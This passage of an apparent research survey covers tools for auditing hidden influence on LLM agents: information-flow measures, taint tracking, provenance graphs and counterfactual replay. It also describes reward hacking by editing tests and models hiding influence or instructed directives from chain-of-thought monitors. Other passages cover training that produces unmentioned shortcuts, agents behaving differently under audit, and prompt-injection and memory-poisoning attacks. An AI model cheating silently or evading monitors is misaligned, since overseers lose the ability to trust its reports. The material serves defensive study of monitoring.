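Xu and colleagues also replayed 120 steps of a Qwen3-8B agent under attack on AgentDojo. With a target of at most 5% missed flows, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels. A policy that blocked consequential actions with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 attacks.

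The labels are the main weakness for hidden influence. A bare order for B doesn't show what decided it, so the labelling models have to guess, and Sightline is trained on their guesses. One check without such labels used unique names, numbers and links that the model had copied into its output. Sightline detected all 476, but these are explicit flows, the easiest kind. Another check covered 84 flows in Qwen3-8B's most confident outputs, where one replacement value left the output unchanged but another changed it. Sightline detected 79.8% of them, compared with 46.4% for a method that removes the input. This is better evidence about implicit flow, although the labelling models had already recognised all 84 as flows.

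### Confident answers and repeated remarks

Xu and colleagues argue that earlier methods fail in two common situations. The first affects GIF and other methods based on gradients, the slopes that relate small changes in an input to changes in the output. In the toner example, the flow was 0.16 bits when the agent gave B a probability of 0.6. If the probability is 0.999 and the same nudges still move the scores by one unit, the formula gives about 0.0007 bits, because small nudges barely change a probability so close to 1. But the remark may be the reason the probability is so high, and deleting the remark could reverse the order.

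This doesn't contradict GIF's proof, since small nudges reveal almost nothing in this case, but it does mean that a score near zero can't show that an input had no influence. Štorek and colleagues describe an agent that turned private notes into a public comment without revealing a home address, and they treat GIF's score of zero for the address as certifying that no information flowed. The proof supports this only for small nudges, so a different address might still have changed the comment.

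Such confidence is common. Qwen3-8B assigned more than 99% of the probability to one token in a fifth of its outputs. On each model's most confident fifth of outputs, GIF's AUROC for separating used from unused inputs was 49% to 65% in its original form and 63% to 75% when the researchers summed the flow into the first 32 output tokens. Sightline's AUROC was 91% to 96%.

The second affects methods that remove an input to measure its influence. These fail when another input has the same content, as with the two forum pages that both contained the remark. Suppose the agent orders from B in 60% of runs when it sees either page or both, and in 45% when it sees neither. Removing one page doesn't change the rate, but removing both lowers it by 15 percentage points.

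To test this, Xu and colleagues added two extra copies of an input and an unrelated distractor to each prompt, then checked whether each method scored the original input above the distractor. The copies lowered the AUROC for removing a single input from at least 92.9% to between 54.0% and 68.8%. Sightline scored 99.0% to 100.0%, because a model can read every copy even when it needs only one. An auditor who finds all the copies can remove them together, but may miss some if two people make the same point in different words.

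The two groups' results conflict. Štorek and colleagues found that GIF beats the attention-based tool RTBAS, but Xu and colleagues found that RTBAS beats GIF overall and that Sightline beats both. One reason may be that the tasks differ. Štorek's group ranked tokens by their flow into an agent's action, while Xu's group mostly tested whether a program's input had been used at all. Each group also wrote its own version of the rival methods. Sightline's advantage on confident and duplicated cases is easier to trust because the mathematics predicts it.

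### What this could add to a text monitor

A text monitor can check whether the reasoning cites the remark as a factor, and a flow measure can estimate whether the remark affected the order. If the flow is high and the reasoning doesn't cite it as one, the remark may be a hidden influence. Neither group tested the two tools together, so this is an inference from what each tool measures.

Even an imperfect flow measure could be useful, because an auditor, unlike the monitor used by Duzan and Cooper Stickland, doesn't know in advance which detail to look for. Suppose a forum page has 200 sentences. Testing each by deletion would take 201,000 runs, with 1,000 for the full page and 1,000 for each deleted sentence. If a flow measure picks out three suspicious sentences, testing only those would take 4,000 runs.

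The reruns would still be necessary. A model may read a remark closely to dismiss it, and neither tool's score shows whether the remark pushed the agent towards B or away from it. Many inputs also have small, harmless effects that no reasonable explanation would list, so a low threshold would produce too many candidates.

The closest experiments use probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's internal activations. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect when a hint had changed a model's answer but the reasoning justified that answer in other ways. A probe applied before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as a language model that read the entire chain of thought, and one applied after the reasoning did better.

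Internal evidence seems to help most when the text shows few signs of hidden influence. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to rely on hints, then compared a probe on its answer tokens with a classifier that read its text. In maths problems, when the model relied on the hint, the hinted answer contradicted the last step of the written calculation 79% of the time. The classifier and the probe did about equally well on these problems, with AUROCs of 92% and 91%. On common-sense questions, where the model could more easily write plausible reasons for the hinted answer, the classifier scored 68% and the probe 81%.

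These probes learned from examples of one kind of hint, labelled by rerunning the model without the hint. An auditor who doesn't know what the influence is has no such examples. GIF and Sightline are designed to identify the responsible input, but these probes don't. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) uses attention to locate the instruction behind an agent's action. Its method separated unauthorised actions from authorised ones with an AUROC of 93% to 99%, but the forum remark contains no instruction for it to locate.

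*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares internal computation with text more directly. The method traces which internal features contribute to each sentence of reasoning, builds one graph from these traces and another from the model's representations of the sentences, and measures the mismatch between the two. The detector agreed with human labels of unfaithful reasoning in 69% to 78% of cases on four datasets, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model reading the text. A large mismatch suggests that the reasoning is unfaithful, but it doesn't show which input the reasoning left out.

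### Following the flow through the reasoning

GIF and Sightline both measure flow from an input to an output. When an agent reasons before it acts, there are three flows to measure:

```
remark    → reasoning
reasoning → order
remark    → order
```

Applying either tool only to the last of these would probably miss most of the influence. GIF changes the remark's embeddings but keeps every other word in the context fixed, including the reasoning, so it can't capture influence that works by making the model write different reasoning. In Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiment, most of the influence disappeared when the words of the reasoning stayed fixed. If the toner agent behaves similarly, the remark could have a large total effect on the order but a small measured flow into it.

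An auditor would therefore have to measure the flow from the remark into each sentence of the reasoning, and from each sentence into the order. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) provides part of this measurement by calculating how much each step draws on the prompt compared with everything that came before it. It reports that models refer back to the prompt as they reach an answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found a similar pattern with hints, where words related to the hint often became likely candidates in the model's internal layers near the word "answer" and near turning points such as "however". Those may be good places to look for an influence entering the reasoning.

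Combining the measurements is harder. An auditor can in principle add up the information that flows from the remark into each successive token, but the correct total is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, and a log contains only one version. Many small shifts could add up to a large effect, as in Macar and colleagues' experiments, even if no single sentence has a flow high enough to flag. GIF's signal also disappears for tokens that are nearly certain once the earlier ones are fixed, and a chain of thought contains many of these.

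Reasoning also repeats information, so removal tests can fail there just as they do when two forum pages contain the same remark. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that block a model's attention to one part of its written arithmetic. The researchers also blocked a neighbouring part because they suspected that the model could recover the missing information from it.

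Sightline would also need new training labels, because its current ones depend on visible signs of an input, and hidden influence on a sentence of reasoning may leave none. An auditor could get labels by deleting the remark, having the model regenerate its reasoning many times, and recording which kinds of sentence become more or less common. The tools were meant to avoid so much rerunning, but auditors would need it only to train and calibrate them, not for every order.

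## Can an auditor reconstruct influence from an agent's log?

GIF and Sightline need a model's weights and internal states, which companies selling access to a model usually keep private. An outside auditor may have only the agent's log, which contains the user's request, the tool calls and their results, and whatever reasoning the model wrote. NeuroTaint, the auditing system from *Ghost in the Agent*, works mainly from such a log after the run has ended. The auditor lists which tools count as sources and which as sinks, and NeuroTaint checks whether each source influenced each later sink.

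### From a log to a provenance graph

A provenance graph shows where the contents of a run came from. In NeuroTaint's version, every node is a tool call, stored with its arguments, session and taint labels. A link between two calls includes the source's label, the kind of evidence for the link and a confidence score. For the toner agent, `read_forum()` and `place_order(...)` would each be a node. The log contains the agent's reasoning, but the graph has no node for it.

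When the agent calls a sink, NeuroTaint uses the graph to find the sources that could have reached it. It then searches the call's arguments for their content with four tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. NeuroTaint adds a unique random marker to the text that a source tool returns. If the marker turns up in the call, the agent copied it from there. This test has to alter what the agent reads during the run.
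2. It measures the longest sequence that the source and an argument have in common, relative to the length of the shorter text.
3. A small language model converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and NeuroTaint compares the lists.
4. It splits a long source into chunks of a few sentences and compares each chunk separately, because one planted paragraph hardly changes the overall meaning of a long page.

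In the case where an agent reworded a confidential patient note for a research memo, the third test links the memo to the note. FIDES, the paper's baseline, also flags this case, but only because the agent read a web page before writing a report. It would flag a harmless research memo for the same reason.

If all four tests find nothing, NeuroTaint runs a causal check. It replaces the source's text with neutral text, such as a message that the search returned no results, to determine whether the agent would still have made the call. The paper illustrates this with the poisoned search result that led an agent to send its findings to an outside address. But the call contains that address, so the second test should already have matched it, in which case the causal check would never run.

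The bare toner order shows the same weakness. The argument `supplier="B"` is a single letter, so by the second test's formula it matches any page that contains a B. NeuroTaint would flag the order as copied from the forum and skip the causal check, which is the only part of the method that addresses whether the remark changed the agent's choice.

### Influence through a saved note

Many agents save notes for later sessions. In the paper's third case, an agent stores a confidential financial forecast and retrieves it three days later while writing an operations report. The second session's log shows only an ordinary lookup in the agent's own memory, so an auditor who reads that log alone cannot tell where the figures came from.

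NeuroTaint saves the taint label with the stored text, and the whole graph when the session ends. It restores the label when the agent retrieves the text, but doesn't run its tests until the agent writes the report. The toner agent might similarly save "B is the usual supplier here" and order from B a month later without opening the forum again. A saved label would let the auditor trace the order back to the forum page.

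The difficult step is deciding whether a note the model wrote in its own words came from an untrusted page. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that signs each memory entry and records which earlier entries the model derived it from, using an algorithm that estimates how much each one contributed. According to *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), an attacker can suppress that estimate so that the system treats the new note as trusted. Treating doubtful notes as untrusted prevents some of these attacks, but it leads to over-tainting again, because the system also blocks legitimate actions whenever a note's origin is unclear.

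### Results on TaintBench

The same researchers built TaintBench to test NeuroTaint. It has 400 scenarios across 20 frameworks for building agents, and half of the scenarios contain a flow from source to sink. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and a scenario counted as detected if the detector flagged it in at least three of five runs. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall (the share of flows it found) of 0.935. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

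| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: exact marker copied | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Flow: text partly copied | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Flow: content reworded | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Flow: small part of a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Flow: decision changed, content absent | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| No flow: ordinary controls | 180 | 1 | 94 |
| No flow: call on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
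| No flow: model could know the content anyway | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The reworded group includes 30 scenarios in which content passed between sessions or between agents. NeuroTaint found 28 of these and FIDES found 5.

The comparison with FIDES is less informative than the gap suggests. FIDES flagged 108 of the 200 scenarios with a flow and 106 of the 200 without one, so its flags barely distinguished the two groups. A detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.667. But FIDES was designed to enforce policies while an agent runs, and it can block a call simply because there is a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. TaintBench counts that as an error if no content or influence passed along the path. FIDES also flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect how the researchers set it up there.

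The 14 same-topic controls matter most for hidden influence, and NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all of them. They resemble a case where an agent reads praise for supplier B and then orders from B because of its price. TaintBench contains few such cases, but they are common in ordinary work because agents usually read about the thing they are about to act on. If half of the 200 scenarios without a flow had been same-topic controls, and NeuroTaint had flagged all of them, its precision would have been about 65%.

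The thresholds raise another doubt. NeuroTaint normally reports a match in meaning when the similarity reaches 0.60, but the paper sets a stricter threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If these policies cover the scenarios without a flow, the detector was less sensitive in the runs where any flag would have been a false positive. An auditor couldn't raise the threshold this way without already knowing which runs were safe.

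TaintBench's labels also describe what each scenario was meant to produce. Two researchers reviewed every scenario template and a sample of runs, but they did not establish the labels by rerunning the agent without the source. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, probably in large part because the stronger model often ignored the planted text. Those cases still counted as missed flows.

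On two older benchmarks, NeuroTaint and FIDES were nearly tied. Their F1 scores on InjecAgent were 0.994 and 0.993 in the basic version, and 1.000 and 0.999 in the enhanced one. Both scored 0.760 on 79 cases from ToolEmu. These benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than flows, so they don't test whether a detector finds the right source.

NeuroTaint is cheap to run. The audit adds an average of 0.25 seconds per run, and each causal query uses about 457 tokens.

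### A prediction, not a second run

According to the prompt printed in *Ghost in the Agent*, the paper's causal check uses a separate model on the auditor's side to compare the original history with a version in which neutral text replaces the source. The model predicts whether the agent would still make the call and rates its own confidence. In one example, the paper says the check "re-queries the agent", but the check is weaker than that because it relies on this prediction without running the agent again.

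Such a prediction can show that the influence is plausible. It is probably reliable when a search result contains an instruction to send data to a stranger and the agent sends it, because little else would explain the call. The toner order is harder because the judge would have to know how this particular agent weighs a small price difference against a delivery record, and the log doesn't contain that information.

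The yes-or-no question also works poorly for a probabilistic agent. Suppose the remark raises the chance that the agent will choose B from 45% to 60%. Without the remark, the agent is more likely to choose A, so a perfect judge would answer that it would not have ordered from B, and NeuroTaint would flag the remark. If the chance instead rose from 52% to 67%, the same judge would answer that the agent would have ordered from B anyway, and NeuroTaint would not flag the remark, even though the effect is 15 percentage points in both cases.

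The test histories appear to have been short, since 457 tokens had to cover the whole query. By comparison, the failed runs given to models for diagnosis in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) averaged about 14,000 tokens each.

Canale and Soulis tested how well current models can correct an agent's failure by reading its log. They simulated the back office of an online shop and collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed its task. Thirteen models read the full log of each run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers then restored the state just before that step, made the replacement and let the same agent continue five times. As a control, they also repeated the agent's original action and let it continue. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control. Models can therefore often find a useful correction by reading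 a log, but even the best model's proposals often failed. A correction can also succeed without undoing the original cause of the failure.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label based on reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. They would accept a predictor validated against actual interventions. This standard seems practical for NeuroTaint, because an auditor could re-run a random sample of the calls NeuroTaint had judged and count how often its predictions were right. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses that kind of scoring. A model reads a transcript and predicts the effect of a change, and its score is based on what happened when the researchers made the change.

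### What a second run can prove

Repeated runs with and without the remark can establish that it changed how likely the agent was to order from B, which a prediction cannot do. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool for such runs. It can replace the result of a tool call, edit the history or force a different action, and then run the agent from that point many times. It reports a range of outcomes with confidence intervals.

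Shah also explains why re-running an agent makes it hard to find the decisive step. Suppose the toner agent opens the forum, compares suppliers and then places the order. If the auditor makes the agent repeat an early step, the agent also makes every later decision again, so the order may change even if the early step didn't matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still significantly changes the outcome. So far, Shah has validated the method only on small artificial models with known causes.

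Re-runs are difficult outside a laboratory. The toner agent can't place a thousand real orders, and the forum page or the prices may have changed by the time of the audit. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. An auditor would need saved tool results and a copy of the ordering system that doesn't spend money.

Even a carefully saved state can be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and had a fixed script continue from each. Five copies restored from the same state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. When they saved that too, the differences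 disappeared. An auditor who compared the copies only with one another would have missed the problem.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses re-runs to stop attacks as they happen. Before each tool call, the system runs the agent again on a version of the outside text that weakens any instructions but keeps the information. It blocks the call if the agent no longer makes an equivalent one. This uses about twice as many tokens as running the agent without protection. The system stopped every attack in a fixed test set, but attacks optimised against it succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5 as the agent. The supplier remark might well get through, however, because it gives no instruction. If the weakened page still included the remark that everyone uses B, the agent would probably place the same order.

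### When the reasoning leaves the influence out

NeuroTaint searches for content by comparing the source directly with the tool call, so the search doesn't depend on what the agent writes in its reasoning. Suppose the agent adds the note "Standard supplier at this office" to the order but justifies choosing B only by its delivery record. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss the forum's influence, but NeuroTaint could still match the note to the forum remark.

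The causal check is more vulnerable to an omission. If the reasoning in the log is "B has a good delivery record, so B", the judge could reasonably expect the same order without the forum page. *Ghost in the Agent* reports no test in which the researchers removed or rewrote the agent's reasoning, so the 37 detections out of 40 don't show how well the check works when the reasoning is misleading. In Gema and colleagues' experiment, reading the reasoning barely helped a monitor, which is not encouraging.

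Even a reasoning trace that discloses the influence can mislead the check. The two histories in the printed prompt differ only in the source's text, so everything the agent wrote after reading the forum page appears in both. If that includes "everyone here uses B, so B", an agent continuing from that point would presumably still order from B with the page removed. A judge who took the question literally would conclude that the page had made no difference.

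The question as written therefore concerns the direct effect, which was only 3 of the 15 percentage points in the earlier toner example. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that to measure the total effect, the second run has to branch off before the event in question. For the toner agent, the second run would start when the agent opens the forum and let it write new reasoning from there. The system built by He and colleagues has a similar limitation, because its second run follows the recorded history up to the current step, including any reasoning that the page has already influenced.

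NeuroTaint also doesn't report whether the agent disclosed a flow, so an auditor would have to check that separately.

### What the links in other tools rest on

Most provenance tools produce some kind of graph, but the links in these graphs differ in reliability. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes links that the software running the agent records, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares. A reason the agent gives in its chain of thought is a declared link. The survey treats declared links as the weakest, since a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions.

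Among the tools it covers, AgentOps and AgentTrace record events such as tool calls and their results. AgenTracer replays failed runs with changes to find the responsible step. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that records where each argument of a tool call came from and treats any unknown origin as hostile. These tools would provide different evidence about the toner order:

| Tool | When it works | Basis for a link | What it could show about the order |
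|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOps, AgentTrace | During and after the run | Recorded events | The agent read the forum before ordering |
| Agent-Sentry | Before each tool call | The recorded origin of each argument | "B" came from the user, the forum or both |
| FIDES | Before each tool call | Labels on everything the agent has read | The forum could have influenced the order |
| NeuroTaint | After the run | Matching content or a model's prediction | The forum probably influenced the order |
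| AgenTracer, Causal Agent Replay | After the run | New runs with a changed step or input | The order changes when the forum page does |

Agent-Sentry could correctly trace the letter B to the user's request, which named both suppliers, so its record could be accurate and still omit the influence.

More detailed logging would not solve this, because even a log of every token would contain only the run in which the agent saw the remark. The survey argues that developers who want auditable agents should keep logging at the level of individual steps and spend the remaining budget on the ability to replay runs and on careful human labelling.

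Scoring the graphs is also difficult, because several different graphs can be defensible for the same run. Two people may disagree about whether a page that the agent read but didn't need belongs among the causes of an order. The survey suggests scoring individual links and giving less weight to those that annotators dispute.

All of these methods also depend on the log being genuine. No system in the survey is reported to protect its logs against later changes, so a company that runs a purchasing agent could delete the visit to the forum before an auditor arrives. Signing the logs would make the deletion detectable, but it wouldn't ensure that inferred links are correct.

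## Which limits of taint analysis carry over to language models?

An auditor with a genuine log and plenty of reruns would still face limits that security researchers found in information-flow analysis decades ago. No checker can identify, for every program, exactly which flows will occur, and trackers work poorly on programs written to evade them. Both problems change when the tracked system is a language model.

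### Why an exact check is impossible for programs

Denning and Denning start from an ideal requirement: a program is secure if none of its executions causes a flow that the policy forbids. They show that no procedure can decide this for every program, using this statement:

```
if f(x) halts then y := 0
```

Suppose the policy forbids flows from *x* to *y*, and a program runs *f*(*x*) and then sets *y* to 0, where *f* can be any computation. The assignment happens only if *f*(*x*) halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever. An exact checker would have to determine whether *f*(*x*) halts. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can solve it.

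Denning and Denning therefore settle for a stricter test, in which their compiler counts every flow the program's text specifies and so rejects some safe programs. They prove that the compiler never certifies an insecure program. Checking programs as they run would also be imprecise, and they cite a proof by Jones and Lipton that no mechanism can reject exactly the insecure executions.

### What an exact check would mean for a model

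A language model on its own does not have a halting problem, because each forward pass performs a fixed amount of calculation and developers cap the length of a response. The context holds a limited number of tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and someone could in principle calculate the exact probability of an order from B for every possible forum page. Undecidability can return when the agent has tools, because a tool may run any program the model writes, including one that never finishes. Time and memory limits on the tools remove this undecidability.

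The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible remarks of five tokens. The order also depends on the reasoning, and a chain of thought of 200 tokens could take 10¹⁰⁰⁰ forms. Auditors therefore have to sample, and measuring small effects takes many runs. When the order rates are near 50%, auditors need about 20,000 runs in each condition for an effect of one percentage point to be twice its standard error.

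Even with unlimited compute and an exact method, an auditor would still have to decide what to calculate. The remark would nearly always have some influence on the order, so the auditor has to measure how much, and the result depends on the comparison. Suppose the agent orders from B in 60% of runs with the remark, 45% with the remark deleted, and 35% with it replaced by a claim that everyone uses A. The remark's effect is 15 percentage points compared with deletion and 25 compared with the replacement, and both figures are valid. Noninterference avoids this choice because it covers every possible replacement and concerns only whether any of them changes the output.

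Denning and Denning's stricter test doesn't help much with language models. It works for programs because their text rules out many flows, but in a model any token may affect any later one, so the test over-taints. Auditors who leave the decision to the model, instead of moving part of it into ordinary software as FIDES and CaMeL do, have to rely on estimates. A rerun experiment, for example, can miss a small effect or mistake chance for one, and it can't provide the equivalent of the compiler's certificate.

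Baker and colleagues similarly relax an ideal requirement for the chain of thought. They ask only whether it contains all the information relevant to predicting one property of the output, such as cheating. They don't require it to represent the whole process behind an answer, partly because it is unclear how anyone would establish the true process for comparison.

This test is also one-sided. The text must contain the information if some monitor can accurately predict the property from it, but when every available monitor fails, the information may be missing or the monitors may be unable to detect it.

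### Models that adapt during a run

Cavallaro and colleagues conclude that taint tracking is far better at protecting trusted software than at containing software designed to evade it. Trusted software is itself benign, even if its inputs are not. In the database example, an attacker controls what goes into the web form but not the code that handles it.

A language model fits neither category well. Nobody wrote its behaviour line by line, and its training may have rewarded things the developer did not want. The model can also adapt during a run, because a prompt can include an instruction to hide something.

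This kind of adaptation has caused less trouble than the comparison with hostile software suggests. In Duzan and Cooper Stickland's experiments, the monitor generally detected instructed concealment more easily than innocent influence, although false alarms explain part of the gap. Duzan and Cooper Stickland also scored the innocent asides with Guan and colleagues' full metric, which penalises false alarms. The scores were 0.16 for everyday choices, 0.18 for multiple-choice questions, 0.49 for ratings and 0.81 for coding. Scores on Guan and colleagues' own tests, which mix several kinds of influence and misconduct, were roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

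The reversal probably occurs because a programmer who writes hostile software works out in advance how to evade the tracker, and the finished program does so without explanation, whereas a model that has just been told to conceal something often works out how to do so in the text that the monitor reads.

But instructions to conceal are sometimes hard to detect. Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026), in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, gave eight reasoning models hidden instructions and told the models not to mention them. Some instructions were harmless, such as writing in formal British English, and others harmful, such as promoting a fictional investment. For all eight models, a monitor that read only the reasoning could distinguish runs with harmful instructions from runs with no hidden instruction. For four of the models, it did no better than chance when the instructions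 were harmless.

Further tests by Shi and colleagues suggest that the harmful instructions stood out mainly because they conflicted with the expert role the prompt gave the model. If that is right, the forum remark should be hard to detect, because it fits easily into a purchasing agent's task. Shi and colleagues also cite experiments by Zolkowski and colleagues in which the strongest pressure from a prompt cut detection from about 96% to nearly 10%.

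Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than every model current in October 2026, and that Gemini models generally have more control than OpenAI's. A monitor that works well because one company's models struggle to conceal things may do worse on another's.

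### Training against a monitor

Training can make a model much more like hostile software, even if the model never plans to evade anyone. Over many runs, the reward favours whatever reasoning passes the monitor, so the model can evade the monitor without the planning that would have exposed it.

Baker and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025. They trained a coding agent that was less capable than the one in their earlier monitoring experiment. The agent could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the tests but failed once the researchers undid the agent's edits. In the first version, the agent earned its reward just by passing the tests. It learned to cheat and wrote about its cheating so openly that a GPT-4o monitor reading only the chain of thought caught nearly all of the cases.

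In the second version, the agent also had to avoid triggering the monitor. It cheated less than the first agent and wrote more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one example, the agent considered plausible fixes and named files to check in its reasoning, then edited a test so that it would always pass.

Selection alone can have this effect. Suppose that 100 runs pass the tests: 60 cheat openly, 10 cheat without mentioning it, and 30 solve the problem properly. The monitor catches 60 of the 70 cheating runs, or 86%. If those 60 lose their reward, training reinforces only the other 40. A quarter of those cheat, and the monitor catches none of them. The 10 silent cheats and the 30 genuine solutions earn the same reward, so whichever is easier to produce may become more common.

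Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor only as a filter after training. An agent generated solutions until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions than the agent trained without it, and didn't cheat more. About a quarter of the way through, its accepted solutions began to contain much more cheating, while the filter kept cheating low for the agent trained without the monitor. However, midway through training, the agent trained without the monitor often couldn't produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

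The monitor in these experiments could not see the agent's actions, and one that saw the edited tests would probably have caught such simple cheating. Baker and colleagues also expect that agents would find more complex cheating harder to carry out without open reasoning. But they could tell when training against the monitor became harmful only because they had a separate way to detect cheating. A developer who relied on the monitor alone would have seen the flags disappear and might have concluded that the agent had stopped cheating.

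### Google's accidental penalty

A developer can create this pressure by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

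Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, adds that this was a small run and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to the frequency of words related to cheating. Over the same period, features of the solutions that are associated with cheating became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have changed roughly as follows:

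| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who tracked only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. The reasoning was still useful, since the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, since they come from one small run and one comparison, but the direction of the change agrees with Baker and colleagues' result.

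### Pressure that nobody aims at the reasoning

Keeping penalties away from the reasoning does not remove all the pressure on it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an experiment with a KL penalty, a common way to discourage a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour during training. With this penalty, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described solving the problem. The penalty wasn't aimed at any monitor, but perhaps honest-looking reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written.

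Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, reaches a related conclusion by analysing incentives. An agent is rewarded for completing its task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns 10 extra points, the penalty is 30 points, and the monitor catches 20% of violations, then the expected penalty is 6 points and training favours the violation. A monitor that caught 40% would raise the expected penalty to 12 points and reverse the incentive, but only until the agent got better at avoiding detection.

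Baum argues that training can also favour motivated reasoning when the reward doesn't evaluate the reasoning directly. For example, the toner agent might learn to argue that a spending limit doesn't apply to urgent orders, if runs containing that argument more often led to a completed purchase. The reasons a reader saw in the text would be there because they made the rewarded action more likely.

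Baker and colleagues list other indirect pressures. If developers fix only the flaws that a monitor finds, they leave in place the flaws that models exploit without saying so, and training may reinforce those exploits. Baker and colleagues had no evidence that this had happened. A penalty on long reasoning could also push more of the reasoning into the model's internal activations. Some models may already write down less of their reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers say this of OpenAI's Astra. Anwar and colleagues' information reward instead pushes models towards more informative text.

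### Measuring influence independently of the text

Suppose that a developer updates the toner agent, and the share of its orders from B that cite the forum remark falls from 20% to 5%. The remark may have less influence, or the agent may disclose less of it. Rerunning the agent with and without the remark can separate these explanations:

| After the update | Orders from B with the remark | Orders from B without it | Likely explanation |
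|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 60% | 45% | The influence remains, and the agent discloses it less often |
| Case 2 | 46% | 45% | The remark has almost stopped influencing the order |

The reasoning could look the same in both cases. Baker et al. and Google also examined the solutions, which is how they noticed that cheating had become less visible. A single order doesn't reveal its cause, so auditors looking for hidden influence have to compare order rates instead. When Anthropic's alignment researchers investigate misconduct by models, they similarly treat reasoning transcripts cautiously and also check how the behaviour changes in nearby runs or when they remove part of the setup.

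Agents can also adapt their behaviour to an audit. Baum warns that an agent that can tell alignment training from ordinary tasks may learn to respect safety rules only in alignment training. Likewise, an agent could ignore planted remarks when it recognises a test and follow them otherwise. Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real purchases with a simulated ordering system instead of inventing test cases. But if a developer penalised the remark's measured effect during training, this would favour both agents that resist the remark and agents that follow it only in cases the audit doesn't cover.
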